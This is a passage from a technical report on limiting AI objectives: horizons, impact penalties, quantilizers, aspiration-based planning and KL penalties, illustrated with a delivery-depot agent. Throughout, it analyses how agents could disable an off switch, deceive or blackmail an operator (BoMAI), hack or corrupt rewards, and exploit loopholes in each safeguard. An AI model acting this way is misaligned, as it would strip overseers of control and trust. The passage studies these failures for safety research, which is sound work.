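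Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested whether language models keep to limits like these. They ran two small models from 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four text-only simulations. At each step the model received the rules and the full history of its observations, actions and rewards, and output one or two numbers. Each model completed 10 runs of 100 steps.

In the simplest homeostasis task, the model had to keep one level near a target. The level changed at each step by the amount the model added plus a random whole number from −5 to 3. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added. When the level was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points per unit of deviation. Both models mostly succeeded.

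With two independent levels, both models sometimes raised one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels close to their targets for about 40 steps, then let the second climb to 227 units above its target. In another, it added larger and larger amounts to one level. At step 99 it added 325 units, which earned 325 points but left the level 10,984 units above its target and lost about 110,000 points.

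In another simulation, the models had to build up two totals with diminishing returns, adding at most 10 units per step, with a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all 10 units into the first total at every step from the 11th onward. At the last step, this earned 0.9 points, while adding the units to the neglected total would have earned 6.3. By then, the penalty for imbalance was 460 points a step. In the remaining task, harvesting a renewable resource, GPT-4o mini took too little and Claude took too much.

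Pihlakas and Kuriakose report no failure rates, so it is unclear how often the models failed. They argue that averages hide the pattern, since failures begin at different steps and affect different quantities, and they published the logs so that readers can count the failures. Some runs succeeded from start to finish. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta add in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that models usually did not recover once they had gone wrong. An explicit hint to balance the two totals helped a lot, but GPT-4o mini still put everything into one total in at least one run with the hint. No independent replication seems to have appeared, and both models are now old.

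*BioBlue* compares the failures to runaway optimization, but an optimizer of the stated rewards would not give up 110,000 points to earn 325. One possible explanation it offers is that the models increasingly copied their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. A revised abstract favors this explanation but leaves open why the runaway behavior appeared only with several objectives. If this explanation is right, the experiments show language models losing track of a bounded objective, not what happens when a system reliably pursues one. A planner that scored its actions with the simulation's own reward formula would not have raised a level that was already too high, which is one reason to keep the objective outside the network.

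### Deadlines and discounting

A deadline removes everything after time $T$ from the objective. The depot's planner then gains nothing from owning more vans tomorrow, so it has no reason to gather resources for later. But it also has no reason to keep the vans working after the deadline. If running the batteries completely flat avoids one last charging stop and raises the chance of success from 99.0 to 99.2 percent, the planner will do it even though it destroys the batteries. A deadline also doesn't remove the incentive to gain power that is useful before 18:00, as the trip to bay 4 showed.

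Discounting, which Dreamer 4's training used, is a weaker limit. With $\gamma = 0.99$ per minute, a parcel delivered in eight hours counts 0.008 times as much as one delivered now. The weight never reaches zero, so a large enough later reward can still outweigh an immediate one. If taking over a rival's fleet let the depot deliver 10,000 extra parcels in eight hours' time, those parcels would count as much as 80 delivered now.

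Discounting works better if the reward per step also has a maximum $r_{\max}$. Everything from time $T$ on is then worth at most

$$\frac{\gamma^T r_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

If the depot can earn at most 1 point per minute, all rewards more than eight hours away add up to no more than 0.8 points, so the planner would not give up one point now for any long-term scheme. But it would also accept permanent damage to the depot's future business for one extra parcel today.

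### A myopic agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) combines a deadline with a restricted domain. Its agent, BoMAI (boxed myopic artificial intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Each episode has a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and the agent gets no reward for the remaining steps.

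BoMAI chooses its actions only for the reward in the current episode. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, and by then it has received all of that reward. Gaining power outside therefore wouldn't help it, even if it knew how.

This argument has a gap, because the agent learns its world model from data. One model might represent the reward as what the operator types, and another as the number stored in the computer's memory. Both fit the past data equally well if nobody has ever tampered with the memory. With the second model, the agent could expect to gain by persuading the operator to start an outside process that later changes the stored number.

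Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use to exclude such models. A model that needs $\ell$ memory cells during an episode gets a prior weight proportional to $\beta^\ell$, with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. A model in which the agent's actions affect its reward through the outside world has to keep track of that world during the episode. A harmless model can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, which takes less memory.

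As $\beta$ approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only harmless models provably approaches 1. The proof assumes that every sufficiently accurate harmful model needs more memory than a perfectly accurate one. The supporting evidence is that, among agents with above-median scores on a set of standard tasks, memory use grew with the size of the environment. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't test it, because none of those agents had to model both a room and the world outside it.

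BoMAI also learns to earn at least as much reward as a human mentor, whom it consults less and less often. No one could run it, because it would have to simulate the entire world many times. The theorem does not cover the early episodes, for which Cohen and colleagues offer only informal arguments.

BoMAI is indifferent to the outside world, so it has no reason to protect it. If the operator asks for a new medical treatment, the most convincing answer earns the highest reward. If the treatment harms patients, the harm comes after the episode and does not reduce the agent's reward. Cohen and colleagues consider deception a failure that people can correct by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. This works as long as the first bad answer does no irreversible damage.

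They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause damage outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. BoMAI could carry out the threat only through the operator, so he can defeat it by doing nothing once he has left. He would have to avoid all action because he may not know which of his actions would carry out the threat.

The depot can't copy this design because its agent earns rewards by moving vans through the town during the episode. Engineers can restrict the agent to a list of permitted actions, but this doesn't limit the consequences of those actions, and charging a van at bay 4 would probably be permitted. MONA, a later training method, keeps the short horizon but doesn't use the room.

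### Preferences only between histories of equal length

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes another way to limit an agent's preferences about time, in which the agent would prefer one history to another only if both are the same length. A history here is everything that happens until the agent stops running.

The proposal responds to a problem that Thornley had formalized as a theorem. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the theorem concerns agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available, that the agent plans by reasoning backward from the end, and that it doesn't care about the button for its own sake. Such an agent chooses according to its preferences between the probability distributions over histories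 that its choices produce. Most agents can achieve more while running, so many of them would prevent shutdown.

Suppose the depot has ten steps until 18:00. The vans deliver 10 parcels per step, and the trip to bay 4 uses up one step. As before, there is a 5 percent chance before each step that the operator stops the agent, unless the agent has cut the console's power. The expected numbers of parcels are

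$$0.95 \times 90 = 85.5 \quad \text{with the trip,} \qquad \sum_{k=1}^{10} 10 \times 0.95^k \approx 76.2 \quad \text{without it.}$$

An ordinary planner makes the trip. Thornley's agent compares the plans separately for each possible run length. If it runs for all ten steps, it delivers 100 parcels without the trip and 90 with it. The trip makes a full day more likely, but the agent has no preference between a full day and a short one, so this doesn't count in the trip's favor and the agent leaves the console alone.

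The agent must lack a preference between a short day and a full day, which is different from ranking them equally. If it ranked every short day equal to every full day, then a full day with 90 parcels and one with 100 would both rank equal to the same short day, and so to each other. The agent would then have no reason to deliver more parcels. A utility function can't represent a missing preference, because it assigns each outcome a number and any two numbers can be compared. The planning rule from the start of the report would therefore have to keep a separate score for each length of day.

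Under Thornley's condition, the agent has no reason to give anything up to avoid shutdown, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working. If bay 4 has the fastest charger and using it saves a step, the agent delivers more parcels by going there, however long it runs before shutdown. It therefore goes to bay 4 to charge and cuts the power by accident.

### Measuring side effects

To prevent that accident, the objective would have to penalize side effects, including ones that nobody foresaw. If it penalized every difference from the starting state, the planner could lower the penalty by stopping other people from changing the town. Researchers have therefore looked for measures that compare the agent's effects with what would have happened anyway, and that count changes in which outcomes are possible.

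Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed, measures the loss of possible future states. Let $\rho(s;x)$ be 1 if the agent can reach state $x$ from $s$ at once, less if it takes longer, and 0 if it is impossible. The penalty is

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \max\big(0,\; \rho(s'_t;x)-\rho(s_t;x)\big),$$

where $N$ is the number of states, $s_t$ the actual state, and $s'_t$ the state if the agent had done nothing. Breaking a vase makes every state with an intact vase unreachable, so it costs a lot. Moving the vase costs little, because the agent can move it back.

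Attainable utility preservation (AUP) measures changes in what the agent could achieve. As *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes it, designers choose some auxiliary reward functions $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which can have nothing to do with the task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most reward the agent could get under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $a_0$ be a baseline action such as waiting. The planner then maximizes

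$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\text{SCALE}(s)}.$$

One choice for SCALE is the total the agent could attain after waiting. The penalty covers gains in ability as well as losses, so it also applies to disabling the off switch, which lets the agent achieve more under almost any reward.

*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) compares the measures in five small grid worlds.

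| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Disabling its off switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Undoing its own good work | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Interfering with other changes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Relative reachability fails the switch test because staying on makes no state harder to reach. A version of AUP that counts only losses fails for the same reason. In the fourth test, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so relative reachability keeps penalizing the difference. The agent therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. With this penalty, a depot agent might deliver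 the parcels by 18:00 and collect them again a minute later. AUP avoids this by comparing each action with waiting at that moment, so earlier rescues don't keep adding to the penalty.

But comparing one step at a time creates another loophole. Let the single auxiliary goal in the depot be a different ten-step job with no deadline, such as sorting returned parcels, and let $Q$ be the chance of finishing it. Once the agent has cut the console's power, that chance is 1. If it waits one step, it can still cut the power afterwards, so the chance is 0.95. The trip to bay 4 therefore has a scaled penalty of only $0.05/0.95$, or about 0.053. Suppose each of the ten delivery steps has a penalty of 0.02. Counting only the steps the agent expects to carry out, the two plans are worth

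$$0.950 - 0.240\lambda \quad \text{with the trip,} \qquad 0.599 - 0.152\lambda \quad \text{without it.}$$

Doing nothing is worth 0, so the planner makes the trip when $\lambda$ is below about 4 and does nothing when it is higher. There is no value of $\lambda$ for which the planner delivers the parcels and leaves the switch working.

The version of AUP that passed all five tests handles such delayed effects by comparing the two cases after a period of inaction. With ten steps of waiting, the chance of finishing the auxiliary job without the trip falls to $0.95^{11}$, or 0.57, and the penalty for the trip rises to 0.76. Any $\lambda$ between about 0.5 and 3.9 then gives the manager what she wants, but she would have to find that range without knowing about the shared circuit.

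*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in larger worlds. A single randomly generated auxiliary reward was enough for the agent to complete its task and avoid many side effects, with a modest loss of performance. This is encouraging because nobody had to list the side effects. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) also proves that, with a suitable choice of SCALE, shifting or rescaling the auxiliary rewards leaves the penalty unchanged, so designers don't have to get the rewards' units right.

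AUP still measures only what the agent itself can achieve. A van parked across a driveway stops a resident from leaving for work but hardly changes what the depot's agent could do, so the penalty is close to zero. In the grid worlds, by contrast, obstacles to other people were usually obstacles to the agent too. The agent could also start a second program that delivers parcels and takes no further orders. This might barely change the agent's own abilities, and no penalty would restrain the second program.

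### Whether a bounded task is easier to specify

Part of the case for task-directed AGI is that specifying an order takes much less information than specifying everything people value. This is clearly true in one way, because the manager doesn't have to decide how many late parcels a new hospital is worth if her agent will never be able to build one. Marklund and colleagues' lower bound fell to at most 2.6 bits once outcomes were counted as the same whenever 100 parcels were delivered and nothing else important changed. But most of the difficulty is in defining "important", which requires the manager to know much of what she would have put into a full utility function.

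Impact measures try to avoid this by treating all changes alike, so they also penalize welcome ones. If the depot delivers insulin, the customer stays healthy and can do many things she otherwise couldn't. Those effects are the reason for the delivery, but they count against it. Designers can exempt a task's intended effects, but they have to specify where those effects end, so that the exemption covers the customer's health but not the traffic jam outside her house.

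The clearest advantage of a bounded task, as with a safety specification, is that people can safely make the limits too strict and loosen them later. Engineers could start with a large $\lambda$ and lower it until the vans begin to move. This is safe only if the useful plans become worthwhile before the harmful ones do, and under the one-step version of AUP, the first plan the engineers would see is the one that goes through bay 4.

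## Limits on how hard the planner optimizes

The limits so far are all terms in the objective, and the planner still looks for the plan with the highest score. Limited optimization changes the rule for choosing a plan and keeps the objective the same. The depot's planner might then not choose the trip to bay 4, even if that trip has the highest score.

### Satisficers

In 1956 the economist Herbert Simon described agents that satisfice. They look through their options until they find one that is good enough, and take it. A satisficing planner with threshold $\tau$ accepts any plan $a$ for which

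$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \ge \tau.$$

A maximizer with a target of 100 parcels buys another van even when its chance of success is already 99.0 percent. A satisficer with a threshold of 95 percent can stop without buying the van.

Stuart Armstrong objected that satisficing leaves open which acceptable plan the agent takes. If any plan meets the threshold, the highest-scoring plan does too, so a maximizer is also a satisficer. In practice, the choice depends on how the planner searches. A planner that tries familiar plans first will probably stop at one of them, while one that refines its samples for ten rounds before checking the threshold may arrive at an extreme plan.

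A threshold that is too high can also rule out all the harmless plans. The depot's plan succeeds 95 percent of the time with the trip to bay 4 and 60 percent of the time without it. A threshold of 50 percent allows both plans, but a threshold of 90 percent allows only the one with the trip, which disables the switch. A manager who doesn't know about the shared circuit would see only that 90 percent is achievable.

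### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a rule that settles the choice. Her quantilizer starts from a base distribution $\gamma$ that people have reason to trust, such as how often human dispatchers would choose each plan. It ranks the plans by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction $q$, measured by base probability. If $M$ is the utility at the edge of that fraction, the probability of choosing plan $a$ is

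$$Q_q(a) = \begin{cases} \gamma(a)/q & \text{if } \mathbb{E}[U \mid a] > M,\\ 0 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}[U \mid a] < M, \end{cases}$$

and plans exactly at $M$ share whatever probability is left. In the version that Turner and Tadepalli use, they share it in proportion to their base probabilities.

Suppose half of the dispatchers' plans deliver 80 parcels, 45 percent deliver 90 and 5 percent deliver 95, for an average of 85.25. With $q = 0.1$, the quantilizer chooses a 95-parcel plan half the time and a 90-parcel plan the other half, for an average of 92.5.

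The safety guarantee follows from the formula, because no plan becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base. For any harm $c(a) \ge 0$,

$$\sum_a Q_q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a).$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the base's. Nobody has to know what $c$ is, so the limit also covers harms that the designers never thought of. If the dispatchers' plans cause a disaster once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with $q$ of 1 percent causes one at most once in 10,000. Over 1,000 decisions the chance of at least one disaster can reach

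$$1-(1-10^{-4})^{1000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about one in ten. The dispatchers' own risk over 1,000 decisions is one in a thousand.

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which summarizes Taylor's work, adds that no other strategy with the same limit on harm does better. If a strategy made some plan more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution, and only that plan were harmful, expected harm could exceed the limit. This caps each plan's probability, so the agent does best by giving the highest-ranked plans as much probability as their caps allow, in order, until the total reaches one, as a quantilizer does.

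An engineer can get the same protection by drawing 100 plans from the base distribution and taking the best. A plan must be among the 100 to be chosen, so the agent chooses any given plan with at most 100 times its base probability. V-JEPA 2's planner also draws samples and keeps the best, but then it draws new samples around those. After ten rounds, its samples no longer come from the base distribution, so this bound no longer holds.

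### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee protects against harms that are rare under the base. Suppose bay 4 is an ordinary charger, and 2 percent of the dispatchers' plans send a van there. With $q$ of 1 percent, the limit on the trip's probability is $0.02/0.01 = 2$, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The trip raises the chance of success, so these plans could fill the whole top 1 percent, and the quantilizer would then disable the switch every time. If only one plan in 100,000 used bay 4, the quantilizer would choose such a plan with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000.

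Taylor found that quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Suppose the dispatchers' decisions do an average of 10 points of harm and 11 points of good. A quantilizer with $q$ of 1 percent could raise the expected harm to 1,000 points, with no guarantee that the good would also rise.

Another weakness she identified is that the factors multiply if the agent quantilizes each decision separately. With $q$ at 12.5 percent, a pair of decisions can be 64 times as likely as under the base, compared with 8 times if the agent quantilizes the pair as a whole. The figure of one in ten above also assumes that single decisions cause the disasters, but some harms come only from a combination of decisions. For example, a trading program might buy or sell one share each minute while another computer records each trade as a 0 or a 1 and eventually runs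 the record as software. Neither buying nor selling is unusual in any given minute, but a long enough sequence of trades could encode a dangerous program.

Quantilizing a whole day's plan at once avoids the multiplication, but then the base has to cover whole days, and good days may be very rare in it. In general, the rarity of good plans in the base limits how well a quantilizer can perform. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* explains that a model that samples a plan once from what a good person would do is very unlikely to take over the world or to solve quantum chemistry, because both are improbable under the base. Suppose dispatchers would produce a brilliant new delivery system once in a trillion plans. A quantilizer with $q$ of 1 percent finds it at most once in 10 billion. To give it an even chance, $q$ would have to be at most two in a trillion, and the bound on the probability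 of a one-in-a-million disaster would then be far above 1, which guarantees nothing. Designers can improve performance by using an exceptionally capable person as the base, but only up to what such a person might plausibly do.

The parameter $q$ is also easy to change. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) describe it as a risky setting in *Embedded Agency*. A manager who wants more parcels can lower $q$ from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, which multiplies the permitted harm by 100, and the depot may look no different until the harm occurs.

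They also argue that a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that quantilize. Suppose the depot's agent may hand tomorrow's planning to another program. Its objective is the number of parcels delivered, and a maximizer would be expected to deliver more than a quantilizer, so plans that hand over to a maximizer rank higher. A satisficer has the same problem, since building a maximizer is a good way to meet a threshold. MIRI replies that a quantilizer won't delegate to a maximizer if doing so is bizarre under its base distribution. That is true, but dispatchers already use route-optimizing software. If a third of their plans include "run the optimizer", delegating is an ordinary action and the guarantee hardly restricts it.

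### Quantilizers with a faulty proxy

The 1,000 depot plans that illustrated the Goldilocks theorem can also show how a quantilizer copes with a wrong objective. Of these plans, 999 deliver 80 or 90 parcels, and one fakes 100 deliveries. The base gives every plan the same probability.

| $q$ | Chance of the fake plan | Expected parcels delivered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 84.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.2% | 89.8 |
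| 0.1 | 1% | 89.1 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 81.0 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0 |

The quantilizer does well here because honest plans that score highly far outnumber the fake one. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues reach the same conclusion in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) for agents whose reward signal is wrong in some states. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the robot the maximum reward.

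An agent that picks at random among states that appear to have high reward can expect a high true reward under three assumptions. The agent can reach any state and stay there, only a limited number of states are corrupt, and high rewards are common, meaning that for any $\delta$ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\delta$ of the states outside a trusted set have a true reward below $\delta$. Suppose there are 10,000 such states, of which at most 25 are corrupt. At least 500 then have a true reward of 0.95 or more. If the agent picks at random among the states that appear to reach 0.95, it ends up in a corrupt state with a bad true reward less than 5 percent of the time, so its expected true reward is above 0.90. A maximizer may instead go straight to a corrupt state.

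Without any limit on corruption, no agent can do reliably well. For every world in which the shower's reward is fake, there is another in which the agent receives the same signals but the shower is good and baking cakes is bad. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so if it does well in one, it does badly in the other.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits the true reward into the proxy and an implicit part that the designers left out. If the implicit part is never positive, so that the proxy can only overestimate, and it costs the human demonstrators at most $k$ on average, then a quantilizer's expected true reward is at least

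$$\mathbb{E}_{Q_q}[\text{proxy}] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

The dispatchers' plans average 85.25 parcels. If hidden damage reduces a plan's value by an average of 0.2 parcels, imitating the dispatchers is worth about 85. With $q = 0.05$, the quantilizer always picks 95-parcel plans and is worth at least $95 - 0.2/0.05 = 91$. With $q = 0.01$, it picks from the same plans, but the guarantee falls to $95 - 0.2/0.01 = 75$, because all the damage could be concentrated in a fifth of them. If the proxy can also underestimate the true reward without limit, only imitation has any guarantee.

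Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated tasks by training networks to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations. In the first, a car has to climb out of a valley to a finish line, but the proxy rewards only its distance to the right. In the second, a one-legged robot has to hop forward, but the proxy rewards leaning forward. In the third, a pinball player can score many points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designers don't want.

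Agents trained to maximize the proxy exploited it in all three tasks, and the quantilizers did better than they did. In the hopping task, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also clearly beat plain imitation, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those was pinball, which should have been the best case because it was the only task that met the conditions of the guarantee. Carey suggests that error may have come from training the networks on a limited sample of demonstrations and from the networks only approximating the quantilizer. According to a comment in Forethought's newsletter, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem.

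### Planning toward an aspiration

Jobst Heitzig, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, and his colleagues give the agent a target to meet instead of a quantity to maximize. The user chooses a quantity, such as the number of parcels delivered, and an aspiration, which is the expected total that the agent should bring about. Unlike a satisficer, which treats 90 parcels as a minimum, an agent with an aspiration of 90 aims for an average of 90 and would not choose a plan that averages 100.

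The planner first works out what is possible. Let $f(s,a,s')$ be the number of parcels delivered when action $a$ takes the world from state $s$ to $s'$. Working backward from the end of the day, the planner computes the highest expected total from each state and after each action:

$$\overline V(s) = \max_a \overline Q(s,a), \qquad \overline Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[f(s,a,s') + \overline V(s')\big].$$

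Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the lowest totals, $\underline V$ and $\underline Q$. The lowest and highest totals form a feasibility interval for each state and each action, and the agent can achieve any expected total inside it.

Suppose a van can go north, with a feasibility interval of $[0,4]$ parcels, or south, with $[5,10]$, and the aspiration is 6. In the algorithm that Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, published with Heitzig, the agent is free to pick a candidate action by any rule it likes. It then gives each candidate an aspiration of its own, by moving 6 only as far as it must to fit into that action's interval. North gets 4, and south keeps 6. Finally, the agent picks the probabilities so that the average of these values is the original aspiration, while giving the free candidate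 as much probability as possible:

$$4\,p_{\text{north}} + 6\,p_{\text{south}} = 6.$$

The only solution is to go south with certainty, even if north was the free candidate. The agent then continues with an aspiration of 6, although going south could yield 10. If the aspiration had been 4.5, which lies between the two intervals, north would have been assigned an aspiration of 4 and south 5, and the agent would have chosen between them with equal probability.

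The aspiration also has to survive good and bad luck. Suppose that after the van goes south, there is an even chance of light traffic, with a new interval of $[8,14]$, or heavy traffic, with $[2,6]$. Keeping the aspiration at 6 wouldn't work, because in light traffic the agent can't average less than 8. So the agent keeps its relative position instead. An aspiration of 6 is 20 percent of the way up the interval $[5,10]$, and the same position in the new intervals is

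$$8 + 0.2 \times 6 = 9.2 \qquad \text{or} \qquad 2 + 0.2 \times 4 = 2.8.$$

The average of 9.2 and 2.8 is again 6. Every step preserves the average in this way, so the expected total for the whole day equals the starting aspiration, provided the aspiration was feasible and the world model's probabilities are correct. The proof also assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and that no state recurs. The second assumption holds if the state includes the time.

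The guarantee alone is weak evidence of safety. An agent could average 90 parcels a day by delivering 100 on nine days out of ten and none on the tenth. An agent asked to restore the average global temperature could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing runaway heating, with the odds set to give the right average. The quantity is also still a proxy, so 90 faked signals meet an aspiration of 90 signals as well as real deliveries do. As with a satisficer, the agent's behavior depends heavily on the level of the aspiration. With an aspiration of a 60 percent chance of success, the depot's planner has no reason to go to bay 4, but it has to go there to meet an aspiration of 90 percent.

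Dima and colleagues therefore use the agent's freedom to choose among candidates to make it safer. The agent can favor actions that make the total less variable, that resemble a default policy, or that keep down what they call disordering potential. This potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future, in Shannon entropy, if it tried to cause as much disorder as possible from a given state. Cutting the console's power should raise it, because an agent that nobody can stop has longer to cause disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against having the agent minimize any of these measures, since it would then be an optimizer again. They suggest that it choose at random, with higher probability for safer actions.

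The method also extends to several quantities. The aspiration becomes a set of acceptable combinations, such as 95 to 100 parcels with at most two hours of overtime, and the feasibility intervals become many-sided shapes. These shapes take a lot of computation, so the planner uses simpler ones inside them, whose corners are the results of a few reference policies. One quantity requires two reference policies, one that minimizes it and one that maximizes it, and $d$ quantities require $d+1$. The planner shifts the set of acceptable combinations to fit each action and shrinks it where necessary. The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the world model. This is practical for a small model but not for a town in which every combination of van positions and battery levels is a separate state.

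For larger problems, agents would have to learn the bounds from experience. In early experiments that Heitzig supervised, learning agents came close to their aspirations in repeated choices between slot machines but fell short in more complicated settings, including a boat race and an empty grid. An ordinary learning agent only has to rank actions correctly, so its estimates can all be too low, but an aspiring agent needs accurate estimates because it uses them to calculate its next aspiration. The agents often did better with a cruder rule that subtracts each reward from the aspiration, even though that rule has no guarantee. When the bounds were trained separately and for ten times as long, the rescaling rule performed as well as the cruder one, but performance in the grid stayed poor. Dima and colleagues later described learning as a viable approach for a single quantity, based on preliminary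 experiments.

### Penalties for departing from a base policy

The Goldilocks theorem used a softer limit, a penalty for departing from a base policy. Developers of language models commonly subtract the same kind of penalty from the reward, usually with the model before reward training as the base. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,\gamma) = \sum_a P(a)\ln\frac{P(a)}{\gamma(a)},$$

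where $P$ is the agent's policy and $\gamma$ the base.

A quantilizer with $q$ of 1 percent never makes a plan more than 100 times as likely as it is under the base distribution, so its KL divergence from the base is at most $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats. A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee a similar limit for every plan, because it limits the logarithm of the ratio only on average, and a few plans can still become billions of times as likely.

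Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed why this matters when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but not extremely rare. Suppose that for a plan drawn from the base, the proxy overstates the result by more than $x$ parcels with probability $1/x^2$. Errors above a million then occur once in a trillion plans. If the agent moves 0.1 percent of its probability to those plans, its average proxy score rises by about 1,000 parcels or more, but its KL divergence is only

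$$0.001 \times \ln\frac{0.001}{10^{-12}} - 0.001 \approx 0.02 \text{ nats}.$$

Suppose a plan's score overstates its true value by more than $x$ with probability $1/x^2$, for $x \geq 1$. Moving all of the planner's probability to plans overrated by more than a million requires a KL divergence of only 27.6 nats from its original distribution. This raises the average score by more than a million without improving real outcomes. If the probability of such an error were $e^{-x}$ instead, moving even 0.1 percent of the planner's probability to those plans would require about 1,000 nats.

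The quantilizer chooses one of these plans at most once in 10 billion decisions. It still gains little from its search, because its top 1 percent may consist mostly of plans with errors above 10 parcels. A bounded objective helps more. If the proxy can't exceed 100 parcels, moving 0.1 percent of the probability raises the average score by at most 0.1 parcels, so the agent has little to gain from a rare error. Here the ceiling on the score makes another limit effective, even though it does little to restrain a maximizer.

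Carey identifies another weakness in methods that add an imitation score to a reward and then take the single best action. When actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does, every exact action has a base probability of zero, so the demonstrations do not limit how bad the chosen action might be.

All of these methods also need a base policy, and engineers rarely have the real one. They have a network trained on records to imitate people. In 2024 Michael Cohen, one of BoMAI's designers, and colleagues objected that such an imitator can make terrible actions look acceptable in situations the records don't cover. Suppose the depot's records cover 10,000 days without a flood. The dispatchers would never send vans over a flooded bridge, but the records contain no evidence of that, so the imitator might give the plan a probability of 1 percent. A quantilizer with $q$ of 1 percent may then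 choose it every time there is a flood.

A KL penalty fares no better if the imitator is a Bayesian mixture of possible policies, $\gamma = \sum_i w_i \pi_i$, where $w_i$ is the probability that the dispatchers follow policy $\pi_i$. Since $\gamma$ gives every sequence of actions at least $w_i$ times the probability that $\pi_i$ gives it,

$$d_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\gamma) \le \ln\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

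One possible policy is "do what the dispatchers do, but use the bridge in a flood". It fits all 10,000 days of records perfectly, so they provide no evidence against it. If its weight is one in 1,000, the agent can follow it for a total penalty of at most 6.9 nats, however many floods there are. The agent also has a reason to bring about unfamiliar situations, because the penalty restrains it least there.

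A more cautious base policy would give each action the lowest probability that any plausible policy gives it, and assign the remaining probability to calling the operator. If even one plausible policy never crosses the bridge, the agent never crosses it either. But on the day of the first flood, when the plausible policies disagree about almost everything, the agent would leave nearly every decision to the operator.

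## What bounds cost in capability

An agent that calls the operator in every unfamiliar situation does little harm during the first flood but delivers few parcels. Bounds can make an agent less useful in three ways. A short horizon rules out plans that pay off later. Relying on a trusted source, such as the dispatchers' records or the manager's judgment, rules out solutions the source would never propose. Checks take up computing power and people's time.

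### Payoffs beyond the horizon

Suppose the depot can install a faster charger. The work costs 3 points now, because it takes a van off the road, and returns 10 points at step 8. A planner with a horizon of eight steps counts a gain of 7 and installs the charger. A planner with a horizon of five steps counts only the loss of 3 and declines. Replanning doesn't help, because the return stays just as far from whenever the work starts. Discounting gives a softer cutoff. With a discount rate of $\gamma$ per step, the planner accepts if

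$$10\gamma^8 > 3, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \gamma > 0.86.$$

A longer horizon would recover the 7 points, but it could also let the planner find harmful detours, such as the trip to bay 4.

Designers can instead keep the horizon short and add the later benefit to the present score. If the manager knows the charger will return 10 points, she can credit them to the planner when the work starts, and even a one-step planner will then accept the work. The critic in LeCun's architecture supplies such estimates, but it learns them from the costs the agent later records. If a plan lowers the recorded cost by tampering with a sensor, the critic can learn to favor the first step of that plan.

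### MONA

In *MONA*, short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, an overseer assigns credit to each action without seeing its outcome (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025). In reward hacking, an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. The method targets hacks that need at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

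MONA is a way to train a policy, but its objective would also suit a one-step planner. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors the action $a$ that maximizes

$$r(s_t,a) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j>t}\gamma^{\,j-t}\, r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

the reward now plus the discounted rewards that follow. MONA replaces everything after the first term with the overseer's approval:

$$r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a).$$

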